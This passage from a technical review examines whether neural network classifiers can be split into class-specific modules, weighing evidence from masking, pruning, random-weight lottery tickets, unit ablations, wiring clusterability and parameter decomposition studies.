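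They also compare the two models' confusion matrices, which count how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. On the low-margin DBPedia-14 inputs, the matrices differ by 0.0700, below the predicted limit of 0.2. They present this as additional evidence, but it adds nothing to the disagreement figure, because two models that disagree on 5.21% of inputs can never have matrices that differ by more than twice that, or 0.1042.

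### Whether language models split more easily

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers mostly keep their decision boundaries when split, while image networks face "intrinsic barriers". They suggest that BERT stores information about each class in a few specific units, and that image networks spread it over many shared ones. They count BERT as passing in their summary by architecture, although it failed one of its two tasks. The evidence for a difference between language and image models is therefore one pass in two language tasks and two failures on a single image dataset.

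Lee and colleagues also give no disagreement or overlap values for ResNet-34 or DeiT-small to support the divide. They write that ResNet-34 failed at every level of pruning, that DeiT-small came closer, and that masks over single weights could preserve agreement only with almost complete overlap. Without the values, a reader cannot tell whether either network fell slightly short or failed badly. They also name Pan and Rajan's convolutional method as a baseline but report no result for it. That comparison would have shown directly whether modules from the older slicing method behave like the original model near the boundary.

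Task difficulty is another possible explanation. BERT-type classifiers usually label about 99% of DBPedia-14 texts correctly and about 94% of AG News texts. The test always uses the fifth of texts with the smallest margins, however large those margins are, so on DBPedia-14 it probably includes many texts that are not close calls. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* likewise found that compression affects easier tasks less. The same compression changed 8–16% of answers on a hard knowledge test and 3–6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

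In Rane's DeiT-tiny result, the conversion changed 3.65% of all decisions, and 84% of those changes fell in the lowest tenth of margins. At least 15% of decisions in the lowest fifth therefore changed, which is above the 10% limit. This network would have failed the contract's agreement condition, although the conversion removed no units and lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points. Rane used a smaller DeiT and 1,000 possible classes, and measured margins in probabilities, so the 15% figure does not carry over to CIFAR-10. The result still shows that an image network can fail at ε = 0.1 for reasons unrelated to whether its classes share units.

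Dropping half of the units may also be a harsher cut for ResNet-34 than for BERT. Halving the channels leaves a quarter of the weights between two convolutional layers, while halving the inner neurons of a transformer block can leave half of the weights that connect to that inner layer. This could explain part of the gap between BERT and ResNet, but not why DeiT, which is also a transformer, failed.

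Even a well-documented failure would not rule out suitable modules, because another search method might find them. One successful set of masks, however, proves that a network can meet the contract. Lee and colleagues have published their code and 1.3 GB of saved models, which should allow others to fill in the missing figures and try other methods.

The barrier may also apply only to masks over whole units. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions in the joint activity of units in pretrained image and language models. They separated a picture's content from its artistic style in image models, and a sentence's meaning from its grammar in language models. In both kinds of model, the same units took part in both functions, so a mask over units would have missed the division.

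These results concern broad properties, which may be easier to separate than classes such as cat and dog. Saha and colleagues also tested the pretrained models by retrieval, for example by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours along the style directions shared its style. Such tests show which directions contain the information, but not whether a classifier would still work using only one set of them.

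## What masking and removal studies say about separable parts

There are at least three possible explanations for why a module recognises its class. The original model may have a separate part for the class, which the mask isolates (separation). The model may be redundant, so that many different subsets of its weights could recognise the class (redundancy). Or the mask search may have built a recogniser from weights that did something else in the original model (construction). More than one of these can be true of the same network.

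### What each explanation predicts

Three experiments can help to tell the explanations apart:

| Experiment | Separation | Redundancy | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a random mask of the same size in every layer | fails | works if there are enough copies | fails |
| Run the mask search on an untrained network | fails | fails | works nearly as well |
| Delete from the original model the weights that only one module keeps | mainly harms that class | does little harm | harms that class no more than deleting other weights would |

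The random mask is the weakest of these tests. Suppose a network contains many copies of a cat detector, each made of 20 weights. A random mask that keeps half of the network's weights has about a one in a million (1 in 2^20) chance of leaving a given copy intact, so it can break every copy even in a very redundant network. Repeating the search from different starting points is a better test of redundancy.

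Software engineers have seldom run these controls on ordinary networks. Qi and colleagues did not compare SeaM's masks with random ones, and Imtiaz and colleagues did not try removing random parts of their recurrent networks. Kingetsu and colleagues report modules only from trained networks.

A few of their other results partly fill the gap. Lee and colleagues' comparison with other pruning rules shows that not every half of BERT-small's units works. CNNSplitter did poorly on one network when its search started from random candidates, which suggests that the search cannot build a classifier from just any kernels. For deletion, the closest result comes from the NeuSemSlice study, where silencing a class's most active units caused damage, but those units may have served other classes too.

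### What a mask can build from random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether training a mask can create a classifier. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, they trained only a mask over fixed random weights. Without a mask, or with a random one, such a network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is no better than guessing. With a trained mask, the best networks reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10.

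Two adjustments raised these results to 98.0% and 76.5%. One gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude but kept its sign, and the other scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Ordinary training of the same designs gave 97.7% and 78.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended this to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They kept 30% of the weights in a large, untrained Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the masked network scores the same, though training all of the Wide ResNet-50's weights gives 78.1%.

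The proposed explanation is a counting argument. A network with n weights has 2^n possible masks, so even if any one mask is very unlikely to work, a wide enough network almost certainly has one that does. In the tests, accuracy was best when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. *Slot Machines* (2021) selects each connection's weight from a few fixed random values, instead of either keeping a single value or setting it to zero. With two values per connection, this reached 97.0% on MNIST.

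Construction is therefore a serious possibility for methods that mask single weights, such as SeaM and the method of Kingetsu and colleagues. It is less of a concern for CNNSplitter, which makes only 940 yes-or-no choices per module in VGG16, compared with the 266,000 available in even the small MNIST network in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. SeaM's modules keep only 4% to 14% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues got poor results when their masks kept very few random weights, which suggests that SeaM uses what the original training put into the weights. However, recognising one class is easier than telling ten or a thousand apart, so a smaller set of random weights might be enough. Running SeaM on an untrained VGG16 would settle whether it is.

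### Using masks to look for functions

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to study how trained networks work. They froze a network's weights and trained a mask on part of its original task, penalizing each weight the mask kept. They then inverted the mask to remove only the weights it had selected.

One network had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Another had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The table shows accuracy after inverting a mask. Guessing would give about 1%.

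| Network | Weights removed | Same operation | Other operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | first addition | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | first addition | 2% | 100% |
| Fully connected | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Fully connected | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |

The networks in the first two rows learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, although one adder could have served both pairs. The operations in the last four rows differ but share inputs and outputs, and the networks mostly failed to separate them. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. In an image classifier, all the classes share an input but each has its own output, so by the same reasoning we would expect them to share early layers and separate in later ones.

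The two-addition task also gave direct evidence of redundancy. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and left the first and last layers complete, accuracy was around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem. Their network had five layers of 2,000 units, and much smaller networks can learn this kind of arithmetic, so such redundancy may be less common in smaller networks.

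Csordás and colleagues tested whether their masks had created a new method of solving the task by applying each finished mask to only half of the network, either the early layers or the late ones. If a mask had created a new method, the masked half should no longer have worked with the untouched half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was the large network for two additions with its early layers masked, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others. This is good evidence that the masks left the original computation mostly intact, although the method was not tried on untrained weights.

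Csordás and colleagues also repeated the search as a control, which the tests of GradSplitter and SAVED did not do. For each of 100 combinations of network and pair of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained two masks. The average overlap between the two was 0.93. Random masks would overlap that much only if each kept about 96% of the weights, and they chose pairs of classes to make the masks as sparse as possible. The search therefore tends to return the same weights. But every search began with a 90% chance of keeping each weight, so the experiment did not test other starting points.

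### Weights that only one class needs

Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten CIFAR-10 image classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. A mask trained without aeroplanes should drop any weights used only to recognise aeroplanes. Accuracy on the left-out class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell only a little.

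This is the strongest evidence for separation in an ordinary classifier. The penalty on kept weights also helps with redundancy, because it favors removing every spare copy of an aeroplane detector.

The design favours this outcome, however. Csordás and colleagues trained each mask to preserve accuracy on the other nine classes, so it is unsurprising that those classes survived. The training data also contained no images of the missing class, so a mask could reduce the loss by lowering that class's score for every image. They kept the last layer's connections to the missing class, but the mask could still lower the score through earlier layers. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a bias against the class, even if the network can still detect it. One could test this by adding a constant to the missing class's score and measuring how much accuracy returns.

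The size of the effect also depends on training. Without dropout, the small network's losses were roughly 30% to 40% lower. This may be because dropout encourages a network to store spare copies of its detectors, giving the search more to remove.

### Removing units and blocks

An older approach is to silence units in the original network, with no search at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

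selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average output on the class that activates it most, and b is its average output on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on trucks and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by silencing it was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 networks, silencing less selective units tended to do more damage. If classes depended on their own dedicated units, silencing the selective units might be expected to do the most damage.

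The result from Morcos and colleagues weakens the case for choosing a module's units by how they respond to a class, but it doesn't rule out separation. They measured damage by the loss over all classes, so removing a unit needed only for trucks can affect only a small share of the total. Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. Suppose three units detect wheels, each outputs 1 on a truck, and the network classifies an image as a truck when their sum is above 0.5. Removing any one or two of them doesn't change the classification, but removing all three stops the network from recognising any truck.

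*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that the earlier result held for single units, but that selectivity was beneficial when many units were removed together. Leavitt and Morcos then added a term to the training loss that discourages selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not need to learn selective units, and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selectivity does matter during the first epochs. A finished classifier can therefore work well without units devoted to single classes, although a class could still depend on a group of units or a set of weights.

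Experiments that remove whole groups also need a control, as *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) inadvertently shows. Its method divides a layer into modules and lets only the most active one work on each image. A term in the training loss makes each choice decisive and keeps all the modules in use. For comparison, Rossigneux and Haroun divided the same layers of an ordinary network into four blocks. They assigned each of 100 ImageNet classes to the block that responded to it most often, removed one block at a time and measured the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

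| Network and layer | Block's own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second hidden layer | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Trained with modules, second hidden layer | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary, third hidden layer | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Trained with modules, third hidden layer | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In the second hidden layer, the gap is almost as large in the ordinary network, whose training gave the blocks no roles. Any block responds more to some classes than to others, and removing it usually hurts those classes more. A larger loss for a module's own class is therefore weak evidence of a separate part unless it exceeds the loss from removing an arbitrary block of the same size. In the third layer, the loss in the network trained with modules clearly exceeds that baseline.

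### Groups in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for parts using only the weights. They treated units as points joined by connections, ignored the signs of the weights, and divided the points into 12 groups with as little connection between groups as possible. Their measure, the n-cut, is

n-cut = sum over groups of (connection weight leaving the group / total connection weight of its units)

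The score is 0 if the groups are completely separate. Fully connected networks with fresh random weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average group's connection weight was on connections to other groups.

A few large weights can make a network look clustered by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. All six ImageNet networks they tested were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled copies, except when trained with both dropout and pruning.

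Groups also became clearer, relative to shuffled copies, when the task had separable halves, such as reading two different digits side by side and adding them. This suggests that training can leave a faint trace of separate computations in the network's connections. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The method uses no images or labels, so the groups it finds may have nothing to do with classes.

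### Finding parts without class labels

Parameter decomposition is a newer attempt to find parts in a network's weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. A mask must keep or drop each weight whole, but parameter decomposition can divide a weight among several of these matrices, so parts can share weights and still be separated.

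Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained such pieces to meet two main conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and reproducing the model's output on any one input should require as few of them as possible. The method uses no list of classes, so training determines what each piece does.

The first test used a small transformer that had to find an earlier appearance of a marker in a sequence and repeat the item after it. This takes two steps, and the decomposition recovered both. The test on GPT-2-small, an early language model, used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The decomposition needed 96 pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete while hardly affecting other examples.

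Construction is a danger here too. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a little of what a model does, training can write new computations into the unused pieces. To discourage this, they replace only some layers at a time with their decomposed versions, so the pieces have to work with the original layers around them. This resembles masking half of a network and makes construction less likely, but two sentences are too few to show how GPT-2-small is organised.

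These parts are also much narrower than an output class. "Basketball" is one of the words GPT-2-small can output, but the parts respond to the tokens of Bryant's name and link that name to the sport. If this is typical, recognising one class may involve many small parts, some of which also serve other classes.

### Whether a class is the right unit

Dividing a classifier by class makes sense because the classes come with the data and each module has an obvious test. Sun and Guyon say that model editing, which is meant to correct one thing a network has learned without damaging the rest, assumes that the network's task can be split into separate sub-tasks. The last layer already has a separate score for each class, and Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that some earlier weights also matter mainly for one class.

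The people who made the dataset chose its classes. A network may more easily learn to detect fur, wheels or blue backgrounds, and combine these features to recognise several classes. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs. The features needed to recognise a cat also depend on whether the other classes are dogs or trucks.

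Rossigneux and Haroun found that their modules follow broad groups such as dogs and vehicles, although the routing never used the labels. Classes from the same broad group shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. They also trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the class pairs that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% by chance. But with 100 classes and at most 16 modules, the modules had to contain groups of classes, so the study cannot show whether single classes would also make good modules.

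Their test of different layers is more informative about shared features. Selecting a single module in the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy by 1.64 points according to their table, though their text gives 3.04. Doing the same in either of the next two layers slightly improved accuracy. They conclude that the features in the first fully connected layer are still too general to divide.

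Meng and colleagues built this idea into CORTEX, which trains language models with one shared module and a separate module for each domain, such as law or computer code. CORTEX compares how each domain's training examples would change a group of weights. If the changes point in similar directions, it assigns the group mostly to the shared module, and if one domain dominates, it assigns the group mostly to that domain's module.

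In an 8-billion-parameter CORTEX model, removing a domain's module raised the loss by 0.156 on that domain and 0.011 on the others. With random assignments, fixed throughout training, the increases were 0.037 and 0.011. Most of the class-module studies lack this kind of control. In a smaller model, leaving out the shared module lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 95.6% and made all six specialised modules less specific to their own tasks. Having a shared module for common features therefore seems to make the specialised modules easier to separate. But CORTEX uses domain labels to create this structure during training, so the result does not show that ordinary networks already have it.

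The evidence fits a network with shared early layers and more specialised later ones better than it fits ten complete, separate recognisers. The low sharing in the last layers of networks trained with MODA also supports this. If so, it can be reasonable to divide the later layers by class, but not the whole network. An engineer who wants several classes from one model could keep a single copy of the early layers and cut only the later ones. Classes from two models would be harder to combine, because each model's later layers depend on its own early features.

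When Rossigneux and Haroun left all the modules switched on during training, the modules still came to favour particular classes, but they did not work reliably when each had to handle its images alone. Evidence that a part specialises in a class is therefore not enough to show that it can be removed and used separately.

### Why an engineer might not mind

A software engineer might reply that a module can be useful without being a natural part of the network. Parnas's criteria for good modules concern what people can change or develop separately, and a developer who needs a small cat detector may not care whether the original model contained one. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2024) covers both kinds of module in language models, distinguishing "emergent bricks", which form during initial training, from "customized bricks", which developers add later for a particular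 purpose.

The reply is convincing when the only aim is to get a working classifier. If a search builds a module that is small, accurate and needs little compute, where the module came from is no reason to reject it. The fair comparison is then with other ways of getting the same classifier, such as training a small network or keeping the whole original model.

The origin matters more when a developer wants to change or explain the original model. Replacing a module that labels some people as gorillas should correct the mistake if that module was its only source. But if the modules for other classes use the same faulty features, they may go on making related mistakes. Similarly, after a class is deleted, a redundant network may still contain the information needed to recognise it.

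There is also less reason to expect a module built by the search to behave well on inputs unlike those used to build it. The disagreements near the decision boundary show that a composed model can differ from the original even on the original task. Developers can deal with this by testing each new combination of modules, but testing uses up some of the time reuse is supposed to save.
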